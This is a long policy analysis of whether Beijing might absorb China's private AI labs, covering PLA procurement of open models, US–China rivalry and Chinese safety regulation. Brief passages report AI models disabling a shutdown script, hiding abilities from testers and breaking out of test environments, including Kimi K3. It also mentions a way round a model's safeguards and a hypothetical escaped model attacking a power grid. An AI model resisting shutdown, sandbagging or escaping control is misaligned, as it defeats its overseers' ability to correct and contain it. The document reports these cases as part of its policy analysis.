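| August 2025 | Translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
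| January 2026 | Servers for a command system | DeepSeek, Qwen | IANS |
| May 2026 | Software development and AI agents on a network without internet | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
| July 2026 | Medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen | IANS |
| July 2026 | A cyber range with "intelligent attack" functions | DeepSeek | IANS |

These tenders are requests, so the PLA may never have received some of the systems. TechCentral reported that Reuters looked at similar tenders and patents in 2025 and could not establish whether all the products had been built. A model's name in a tender also does not show that its developer cooperated. In 2024 Reuters found that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot on Meta's open model Llama, whose terms forbade military use.

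Even when a model's weights are free, running it requires expensive chips. The 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes even if each is compressed to half a byte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so the laboratory that asked for 16 in May 2025 could not have fitted K3 on them. The models it named are much smaller. A PLA unit that wanted to run the largest open models for many users would need far more hardware or a cloud provider willing to supply it.

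### Buying through contractors

Most PLA units would rather buy a finished system than build one. A contractor takes an open model, adapts it to the task, installs it on a server and sells the package. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of PLA notices over about six months in 2025 that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, sells computers with Huawei chips and has clearance for classified work. In October 2025 The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters investigation that found DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders from that year and Qwen in only one. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

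The best figures on who sells AI to the PLA come from McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They defined AI broadly enough to include drones, data processing and virtual reality. Of the 1,560 organisations that won a contract, they examined the 338 that won at least two. Of those, 243, or 72%, were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state enterprises or research institutions, but state enterprises won most of the money.

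| Supplier | Total value | Share of value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State enterprises | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

About a quarter of the notices gave no value, and some companies that report no state ownership probably have hidden ties to the state. The data also leave out classified contracts and most notices from early 2023. Still, the PLA's interest seems to be growing, since notices from May to December rose by a fifth, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, from an earlier study, contains only 343 notices for eight months of 2020, but they were collected with a different search method, so the counts can't be compared directly.

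The leading private supplier was iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the voice-recognition company iFlytek and won 20 contracts. Satellite-data and drone companies came next. The frontier labs would have clear reasons to stay away. All the contracts in the table's middle row, spread over two years and 243 companies, were worth slightly less than Z.ai's 2025 revenue. Secrecy rules for weapons work also generally exclude companies with foreign investors, which would be a problem for Alibaba, ByteDance and other labs with foreign shareholders, though the state can make exceptions.

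A state laboratory has fewer such problems. The Institute of Automation, a state body that could absorb a private lab, won five contracts in the CSET data, including one for audio-processing algorithms.

### Joint research

Military researchers study and use the private labs' models. A senior designer at the Shenyang institute that develops Chinese fighter jets said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek, according to the Jamestown Foundation. But such use does not make the developer a military partner, and there is no good public evidence of a frontier lab doing joint weapons research with the PLA.

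Much of the known research does not depend on Chinese labs. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, many of which involve distilling a strong model into a small one for local use. Researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise military source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could work entirely inside military networks. Others used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that it could run on a drone that had lost its communications. The PLA evidently has people who can adapt at least small models themselves.

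### American accusations and the companies' denials

Some American officials allege much closer ties. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official said the company appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry, and that it had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. DeepSeek did not respond. The count is weak evidence of cooperation, because it could include tenders that involve only a downloaded DeepSeek model. Providing services would be a direct tie, but the official published no evidence that DeepSeek had done so. That November the Financial Times reported that a White House memo accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military with operations against American targets. Alibaba called this completely false, and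 the newspaper could not verify the claim.

The most specific allegation concerns Z.ai. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China reported that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The bureau is thought to handle signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. American intelligence agencies use that phrase for a conclusion that is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough to warrant more certainty.

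IANS notes that the committees did not say what the visitors discussed. Anyone can download the model, so the visitors would not have needed to come just to get it. They might have wanted technical help or an early look at the next model, or come to warn the company about foreign hackers. If they wanted an unreleased model, the intelligence law would give them a good basis for requesting it. When the US Commerce Department blacklisted Z.ai in January 2025, it accused the company of advancing China's military modernisation. Z.ai said the decision had no factual basis.

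The Pentagon keeps a list of "Chinese military companies". It added Tencent in January 2025 and expanded the list to 188 companies in June 2026, including Alibaba and Baidu (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*). The law allows the Pentagon to list companies that don't supply arms if they contribute to military-civil fusion, for instance through research projects with China's industry ministry (MIIT). In 2025 a US judge rejected several of the Pentagon's reasons for listing the drone maker DJI but upheld the listing, partly because a Chinese government body had officially recognised the company's technology centre. Being on the list is therefore weak evidence that a lab sells models to the PLA.

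Alibaba sued to get off the list, arguing that the Pentagon had no evidence for its claim (Dang, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*, 2026). A spokesperson told Global Times that the company was not "part of any military-civil fusion strategy" (*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026). Baidu and Tencent have also rejected their listings. Alibaba's denial could be true even if a PLA unit were running Qwen.

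In June, the Cairo Review found no evidence of deep military work by Chinese labs. It contrasted them with Anthropic, which has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. Most of the findings that the House committees published five months later fit the same view, since a tender for an open model requires nothing from the lab. The visits to Z.ai are the main exception. The public evidence still best supports shallow involvement, though it would not include classified contracts.

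### When a download would not be enough

Open models already give the PLA substantial capabilities. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. Because the PLA can download Z.ai's model, it has little need to own the company.

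The PLA would need another way to get the labs' best models if the labs stopped publishing them. This has partly happened already. Cheung and Wang note that ByteDance keeps Doubao closed and that Alibaba held back Qwen 3 Max. Chinese legal scholars have also proposed keeping the most sensitive models closed for security reasons, which would shut out the PLA's contractors as well as foreigners unless the state made other arrangements. The state could solve that problem without changing who owns a lab by ordering it to install a copy of its model at a secure military site. No lab is publicly known to have received such an order.

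A closed model would also be harder for an enemy to exploit in a war. If the PLA relies on a model that anyone can download, American engineers can study an exact copy and search for inputs that make it fail. Some Chinese military analysts already worry about this kind of manipulation, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The PLA can train its copy further on secret data, but some of the original weaknesses would probably remain. It might therefore want a lab to train a separate military model from scratch.

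Training a model for specialised military tasks would take much more help from its lab than downloading it does. Experts at a PLA artillery academy complained that DeepSeek's R1 was too big for small drones, while the V3 model reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. The PLA may be able to fix such faults in small models itself, but retraining a model the size of Kimi K3 would take the lab's own engineers and many chips. Beijing could second the engineers, or have the lab set up a subsidiary without foreign shareholders so that the subsidiary could get clearance for secret work. A state enterprise might then buy the subsidiary, which would count as absorption if the core research team went with it.

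In a crisis over Taiwan, the PLA would also want guaranteed computing power and engineers on call to repair a model that failed. It could reserve both by contract in peacetime. Without such contracts, the state could take the chips under the mobilisation law, but it could not use the law to speed up repairs.

Beijing would have a strong case for owning a lab that developed a closed model far better than any open one at planning military operations or breaking into computers. The PLA would want to use the model first and might want to stop everyone else from using it. In that case, Beijing would be asking the company to stop selling its most valuable product, possibly for good, and buying the lab could be simpler than compensating it for every lost sale.

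## How a US government AI project could push Beijing to consolidate

A US government project to build AGI could give Beijing a reason to merge its labs even if they were serving the party-state well. If Washington took charge of American AI research, Beijing could see a weapons programme and start its own, as in an arms race. According to the Cairo Review, the biggest danger is that each government mistakes the other's limited controls for militarisation.

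### Four steps and what each assumes

1. Washington draws its labs much closer or merges them. This assumes that American leaders want to do so and can overcome resistance from the companies and the courts.
2. Beijing concludes that the purpose is military, or that the United States is about to gain a decisive lead. This assumes that Chinese leaders believe advanced AI can settle a contest between great powers.
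3. Beijing decides that private Chinese labs are too slow, too leaky or too independent to respond. This assumes that private management is what makes them so.
4. Beijing puts the labs under one project. This assumes that a merger would help in time and that milder measures would not.

Each step is plausible, but Beijing consolidates only if all four happen. If each step had, purely for illustration, a 60% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all four happening would be 13%. Even if Washington were certain to merge its labs, the chance that Beijing would follow would be only 22%.

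Beijing could easily reach the conclusion in step two by mistake. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a programme is meant to protect hospitals from hackers or to attack Chinese networks. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right.

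The third step is the weakest. Chinese labs trail mainly because they have fewer chips, and a merger would not produce more chips. Beijing can deal with leaks through travel limits and tighter security. The labs' independence would be a better reason to absorb them, but no frontier lab is publicly known to have defied a serious order from Beijing.

The same process could start in China. The Cairo Review lists a Chinese breakthrough among four events that could push Washington towards much tighter control of US labs. If Beijing merged its labs as a precaution against a US government project, it might therefore prompt Washington to start one.

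### How far Washington has gone

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted the government to fund leading AI and cloud companies through long contracts rather than replace them with a state laboratory. Congress has not created the programme. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, and the White House compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it is a scientific computing platform that the Energy Department runs with private partners.

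A real merger might rely on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains that the president can use it to make companies accept defence contracts and to control the distribution of essential materials. Without buying any company, the government could direct so many chips to one project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this. President Biden's 2023 order used it only to make developers report on large models, and Trump cancelled the order in January 2025.

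In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who should set limits on military use of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had already put the models into classified systems, but it ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to The Cairo Review, the government held that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful uses. By June, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

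On 2 June Trump signed an order on early government access to frontier models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough cyber skills to count as "covered". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump had postponed an earlier, broader version, reportedly after technology executives objected.

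Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Anthropic shut both models down for all customers to be sure of complying (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

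Accounts of the reason for the order differ. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud business had warned officials of a way around Fable's safeguards, and doubts that Chinese access to Mythos was the main cause. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* attributes the order to a hacking incident linked to China. If Chinese officials believed the Examiner's account, they would have more reason to see the order as aimed at them.

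The US government first restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 American organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

Trump has also shown interest in the government owning shares in the leading labs, after it took a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" as a possible response to superintelligence. But Trump has resisted new limits on the labs since the summer, and American companies still choose their own research and compete with one another. Washington has mostly stayed on the second rung of the six-rung ladder of control, with one brief use of compulsion, and has not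 tried to consolidate the labs.

### How Chinese officials and commentators read these steps

Chinese commentary gives no single, coherent account of the American threat. The Cairo Review describes the analysts whose reading best fits the arms-race argument. They take the Pentagon dispute, and Anthropic's placing of engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security once AI becomes strategically vital. Anyone who believes this would expect American labs to serve the armed forces whatever their founders want. The Cairo Review expected the Fable restriction to strengthen this belief.

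Other commentators see American weakness. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators said in July that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, especially after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries. They expected more American controls and thought these would only make Chinese firms more self-sufficient. If Beijing believes the US is falling behind, it has little reason to copy a US government AI project.

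A third view, which nearly contradicts the first, comes from the commentary on Qiushi's website about the Hugging Face break-in. It blamed Washington for leaving too much to the market. A leader who agreed might supervise Chinese labs more closely, but in response to American companies having too much freedom rather than to the US government taking them over.

Chinese officials have mostly talked about cooperation. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leading AI powers needed to work together on governing the technology (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Diplomats would probably say this even if their government were alarmed, so it is weak evidence that Beijing is calm. Still, no senior official is known to have cited the American steps as a reason to merge China's labs.

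### Does Beijing's restraint count against the argument?

Beijing's visible response has been to guard Chinese technology by restricting researchers' travel, undoing Meta's purchase of Manus and discouraging American investment in the labs. These measures suggest Beijing thinks the labs leak technology, which is one of the complaints in step three. But most of them began before Washington's steps in June 2026, and the first travel limits came 15 months earlier. Fear of losing Chinese technology to foreigners explains the measures better than fear of an American state project. The state bought DeepSeek shares after June, but those purchases have a good commercial explanation.

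The absence of a merger is weak evidence of how Beijing would react to a real American project, because Washington has not started one. Suppose an analyst gave the arms-race argument a 50% chance of being right in June. The chance that Beijing would still leave its labs separate after the mild steps Washington has taken so far might be 90% if the argument is right and 98% if it is wrong. Six months without a merger should then lower the analyst's confidence only from 50% to 48%. The evidence does count against a stronger version of the argument, in which any closeness between American labs and the Pentagon is enough to make Beijing centralise.

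The trigger for consolidation may be an American model rather than a US government project. The Cairo Review suggests that Beijing's most important reason for harsher measures might be evidence that an American or allied lab had crossed a dangerous capability threshold while China still depended on firms whose interests differed from the state's. A private American company could provide that evidence, and a large federal project that produced mediocre models would probably worry Beijing less than one exceptional model from a private lab. Centralisation in Washington would matter mainly as a clue to what American officials had seen and what they planned to do with it.

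### Why Beijing might copy the private model instead

If the United States kept its companies private and still got the military tools it wanted, Beijing could conclude that ownership was unnecessary. The Cairo Review predicts that American labs will end up like defence contractors, with private owners, security clearances and an obligation to put the government first in a crisis. China could copy this arrangement by testing models before release or installing them at secure military sites, neither of which requires a merger.

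Beijing may also doubt that reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that rivals would soon copy an AGI system, much as the Soviet Union ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years. Approving a model for the most sensitive American military systems can take more than 12 months, so a lead of a few months might disappear before soldiers could use it. Graylin compares the contest to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In this comparison, the United States hunts the stag of superintelligence by itself, while China collects hares by putting cheaper AI to work across its economy.

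If Chinese leaders see it this way, an American crash programme would look like an expensive mistake, and they would do better to let their private labs continue. However, Graylin was trying to persuade Washington to change course, and he put the Chinese lag at only two to three months, which makes catching up look easy. Most tests showed a much longer lag. The argument would also be much weaker if AI began to improve itself, because a lead of a few months could then grow before China could copy anything.

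A lasting American project might even help China's private labs. In June, Washington briefly barred foreign nationals from the best American models. If it made such a ban permanent, many Chinese researchers at American labs couldn't do their jobs. Some would go home, and DeepSeek or Moonshot could hire them.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Talks could interrupt the chain at step two by giving Beijing better information. The two governments agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI. Fudan University analysts noted that trade negotiators were coordinating the dialogue, and expected this to shift it towards export controls and the governance of models. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials on 20 September, the Americans kept chip controls out of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

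Trump and Xi approved an AI incident channel and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" at the White House that week. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel. Xi said at the White House that AI must remain "always under human control", according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

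In November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the governments to compare how they test models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

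The channel would be most useful after an accident. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick warning could persuade Beijing that it was not under attack and keep it from requisitioning its labs' computers to respond. But shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

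The channel would do much less to calm fears about a decisive lead. Neither side has to reveal how good its unreleased models are or whether it plans to merge its labs. Beijing would also struggle to trust reassurances from the government it was worried about. Exchanges on testing might help more, since each side would learn what the other considers dangerous, but they could backfire if the Americans described a capability that no Chinese lab had.

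### Visible, secret and allied projects

A visible American project would put the most immediate political pressure on Beijing. Congress would debate its budget, famous researchers would move to it, and Chinese advocates of a national project could cite both. But Beijing could also follow the project's progress and see its delays. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of war as high under an American national project and medium if the government leaves development mostly to companies. Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt over either course, base these ratings on their own judgement. The national project they describe would also seek unilateral control over AI worldwide, which would alarm Beijing far more than a public programme to secure American labs.

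A secret project would provoke no reaction until Beijing found out. The project would be difficult to hide completely because it would need huge data centres and many well-known people, but it would be much easier to hide how well its models worked. In the collection on the AGI race, Sarah Kreps argues that such uncertainty is the main source of danger, and that a faster but more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees in the same volume, arguing that speed encourages developers to neglect safety. Kreps's point seems more relevant to Beijing's decision, because officials who discovered a hidden project would have to guess its progress and would probably assume the worst.

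The Soviet response to the Manhattan Project suggests that discovering a US project might not be enough to make Beijing merge its labs, though. Soviet spies told Moscow about the American bomb effort during the Second World War, but Stalin kept his own programme fairly small. In August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he put it under a powerful special committee and gave it first claim on resources. China's leaders might likewise start with a modest state effort and merge their labs only after seeing what the American project had built.

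An allied project, with countries such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would be harder to keep secret and slower to organise. Its members might also restrain Washington, making a surprise attack less likely. But Beijing could easily see it as a coalition to contain China. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has suggested an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that might include China. An offer to join would make an allied project less threatening if Beijing believed the offer.

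China's private labs would be in greater danger if an alliance also closed its members' data centres to all Chinese companies. Being private lets the labs rent chips there, and Beijing would lose that reason to keep them private.

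## Safety and social stability as reasons for tighter control

Beijing would have reasons to tighten its control of the labs even without American competition. Party leaders worry that AI will produce politically dangerous text, put people out of work, help attackers and escape human control. They could also come to fear a successful lab as a rival to the Party. Each worry calls for a different kind of control, and most give Beijing little reason to own a lab.

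### Political content

Censorship is still Chinese regulators' first concern. People close to them told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. But the content rules have become easier to comply with. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules that required AI training data and answers to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could meet. After scholars objected publicly and Baidu lobbied quietly, the final version in July was much less strict.

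*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) suggests one reason officials relaxed. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden remark about Tiananmen does far less damage than a post that millions share. Registration and the threat of closure already limit this risk well enough. A much more persuasive AI would worry the censors more, but they could still take it off the market without owning its maker.

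### Jobs

Unemployment has become a serious worry much more recently. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Matt Sheehan describes asking about a dozen people who influence Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks. They ranked job losses sixth in early 2024 and second two years later, almost level with misinformation. He calls the exercise very unscientific, but official language changed in the same direction. In 2024 the national AI safety framework, a set of guidelines that a standards committee revises every September, mentioned only changing views on employment. A year later the committee expected "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor".

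Several policy advisers separately told Sheehan that events in Wuhan had changed officials' minds. In June 2024 a taxi company there published a letter accusing technology firms of taking drivers' "rice bowls", partly because of Baidu's robotaxis. A robotaxi then hit a pedestrian, and the argument spread across Chinese social media. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the robotaxis by ordering and cancelling rides, but he found no record of it. Such a protest would explain officials' alarm better than the letter does, because the Party is very sensitive to organised action.

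In its AI+ plan of August 2025, Beijing called for assessments of AI's risks to employment, and in the Five-Year Plan it promised to address AI's effects on jobs. In October 2026 the State Council's General Office issued guidelines with 18 tasks, including a system to monitor job losses and give early warning of them (Xinhua, *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances*, 2026). According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), officials want AI used first in dangerous work and in industries short of labour. They want to manage how widely and how fast it spreads in labour-intensive industries.

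A court has also ruled that companies cannot dismiss workers or cut their pay simply because technology has advanced, Fortune (2026) reported in May. The ruling may offer little protection. Chinese internet users quoted in ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* pointed out that few workers go through arbitration, and that employers risk at most having to pay the severance they already owed.

All these measures apply to the employers who use AI, which makes sense because owning DeepSeek would not stop a call centre from replacing its staff with a model it had already downloaded. Ownership would also make the Party the owner of a product used to replace workers. If unemployment rose sharply, Beijing would do better to restrict adoption and let private companies take the blame.

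### Cyber and biological attacks

On 13 September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Absorbing Chinese labs would not remove that danger. The state might want their engineers to help with defence, but it could assign them that work without taking over the labs. The Five-Year Plan focuses on protecting the infrastructure itself. Mei Danowski notes in DigiChina's forum that it calls for security reviews of critical infrastructure and, for the first time in such a plan, backup and disaster-recovery systems.

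Chinese models can help attackers too. A major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against cyber misuse, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI. Officials have been slower to discuss biological weapons. The same newsletter notes that a government white paper on arms control covered AI and dual-use chemicals but no other weapons risk from AI. By September 2026 the regulator had also flagged the combination of AI and biology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026).

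China's revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new article on AI that provides for better ethics rules, risk monitoring and supervision, but it does not yet give developers any specific new duties. The natural next step would be to require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and perhaps to limit publication of the weights of models that fail.

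### AI that escapes human control

At the April 2025 Politburo session, Xi warned that AI could bring "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The safety framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) writes under the CAC's guidance, shows how official thinking has developed since.

In the first version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2024, the committee TC260 did not rule out a future AI that copied itself, acquired resources and competed with people for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes beyond hypothetical cases, citing industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from testers and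 broke out of a test into real outside systems. In the preface, the committee describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement and asks whether its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control.

The framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told state television that regulators could still measure companies against it (CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). The framework makes companies mainly responsible for safety. They assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks, as an official researcher explains in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Under separate guidelines from May 2026, developers of AI agents must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from bad behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions.

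Observers disagree about how much of this reaches the labs. At the Shanghai AI conference in July, Alvin Graylin heard that loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities and that they treated safety as a compliance matter. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking. Both can be right, because Xi can change official language much faster than a lab can change its research. In late 2025, the think tank that tested the coding models still gave loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Since then, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has got around the limits of a British test environment, so Chinese regulators now have an example from a Chinese lab.

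The fear that a model could escape gives Beijing a much better reason to enter the labs than the other three fears do. An escape could happen before the developer releases the model, a stage that registration generally does not cover. The state would need people or monitoring equipment inside the lab, and a way to stop the work quickly.

### A lab that could rival the Party

Beijing cracked down on Alibaba, Ant and Didi partly because their founders had gained power by controlling payments, data and services that hundreds of millions of people used every day. A lab with AGI could have much more power. Its models might write software for banks, advise ministries and break into almost any computer, and officials who depended on those models would struggle to overrule the people who ran the lab.

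The Party insists on commanding the army itself. If China's leaders came to see an AI system as a comparable source of power, they would probably want to command that directly too. This is the strongest domestic motive for absorption, because a loyal founder can change his mind and even a well-regulated company keeps some independence.

No Chinese lab is close to that position today. Seven companies offer broadly similar models, so a ministry that distrusts one can switch to another. Beijing also closely watches DeepSeek, the most prominent lab. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that authorities in Zhejiang province screen investors before they meet DeepSeek's leaders and have told headhunters not to approach its staff.

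A merger could make the problem worse by giving one organisation the power now spread across seven labs. State ownership would not guarantee its loyalty either. Zhou Yongkang, once the Party's security chief, built much of his network in the state oil industry. In 2015 courts jailed him for life and sentenced his ally Jiang Jiemin, who had chaired the state oil company CNPC and then run the state-asset regulator SASAC, to 16 years. Xi might reasonably prefer several private labs, none of them indispensable, to one state lab whose director could become the most powerful official in the country after him.

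### The cycle of control and growth

Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing tightens control over technology when it feels strong and loosens it when it feels behind. They divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
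| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US or ahead in some fields, such as face recognition | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, then 8.4% | Platform crackdown, rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer AI rules, delayed AI law |
| From early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek | Weak, with venture funding for AI start-ups down by almost half | Unsettled |

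Their own figures suggest that technological confidence and the economy had pushed policy in opposite directions before 2025, although their account calls that year the first time. Between 2017 and 2020 the economy grew well while Chinese AI was still catching up, and Beijing kept the rules light. If that case is a guide, confidence in technology matters more than growth, and control should have tightened after DeepSeek's success. But four periods are very few to build a theory on.

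If the cycle holds, Beijing's response as AGI nears will depend on who is ahead. If a Chinese lab led the world and the economy was doing well, Beijing would tighten control more than ever. If an American lab got there first, Beijing would loosen its rules to help Chinese companies catch up, as it did after ChatGPT. Under the arms-race argument, Beijing would merge the labs in that same situation. The two predictions are partly compatible, since Beijing could cut regulation and still direct most of the country's chips to one project. But the only comparable shock so far, ChatGPT, led to more freedom for companies and no merger.

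AGI could also bring economic growth without social stability. If machines did most of the work, output might soar while millions of people lost their jobs. Unemployment would then make tight control look necessary, and Beijing could afford it because of the growth.

Events in 2025 and 2026 fit the cycle only in part. Beijing tightened control most over researchers and foreign investors, through the travel limits and the Manus order. Rules on products grew more slowly and included mandatory labels on AI-generated content from September 2025 and a ban on AI partners for minors (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). China still has no general AI law, though a senior foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that it was speeding up research on one. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging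 AI Risks*, the CAC keeps its influence through the yearly frameworks instead. This mix is roughly what one would expect from a confident government with a weak economy.

The cycle explains 2026 less well. Chen Yixin's article about Mythos shows that the minister felt vulnerable, and under the cycle, a government that feels vulnerable should loosen control. Particular events, such as the sale of Manus and the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, seem to have mattered more than the general mood. Even if control tightens, the labs could face fines, new directors and restructuring rather than absorption, as the big platforms did.

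### Would inspection be enough?

One argument for state ownership is that it would make dangerous findings easier to keep secret. Suppose a lab discovered that its new model could design a dangerous virus. A private lab might have to share that finding with outside testers and perhaps its shareholders, and employees who knew about it could leave for a rival. A state lab could classify the result and keep the staff under military-style secrecy rules.

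Merging the labs would also leave fewer places where an accident could start. If each of seven labs had an independent 5% chance of a serious escape in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Competition adds to the risk because a lab that stops to run more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. But the merged lab's own risk might be well above 5%, since it would have all seven labs' chips and could build a more dangerous model sooner.

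If Beijing owned a lab, it could also halt the work for months without worrying about sales, though it can probably halt a private lab too. The hard part is knowing when to do so, which requires good inspectors.

State ownership of the labs would make good inspection harder, because the state would be checking its own project. China's railway ministry, for example, was responsible for building the high-speed lines, running them and regulating their safety when two trains collided near Wenzhou in July 2011, killing 40 people. The government's investigation blamed badly designed signalling equipment and the ministry's lax management. In 2013 Beijing abolished the ministry and gave safety regulation and train operation to separate bodies. The trains stayed in state hands, so the state can own an industry and still have a separate body inspect it.

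That separation would be hard to keep in a national AGI project. The project would probably answer to the Central Science and Technology Commission, whose head, Ding Xuexiang, is one of the Party's top seven leaders. A CAC inspector who found a serious fault would have to challenge someone far more senior, and no rival lab would be left to notice the same fault. Ding said in Davos in January 2025 that drivers cannot accelerate with confidence unless their brakes work (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*), but in a project under his commission, the same people would control both development and safety.

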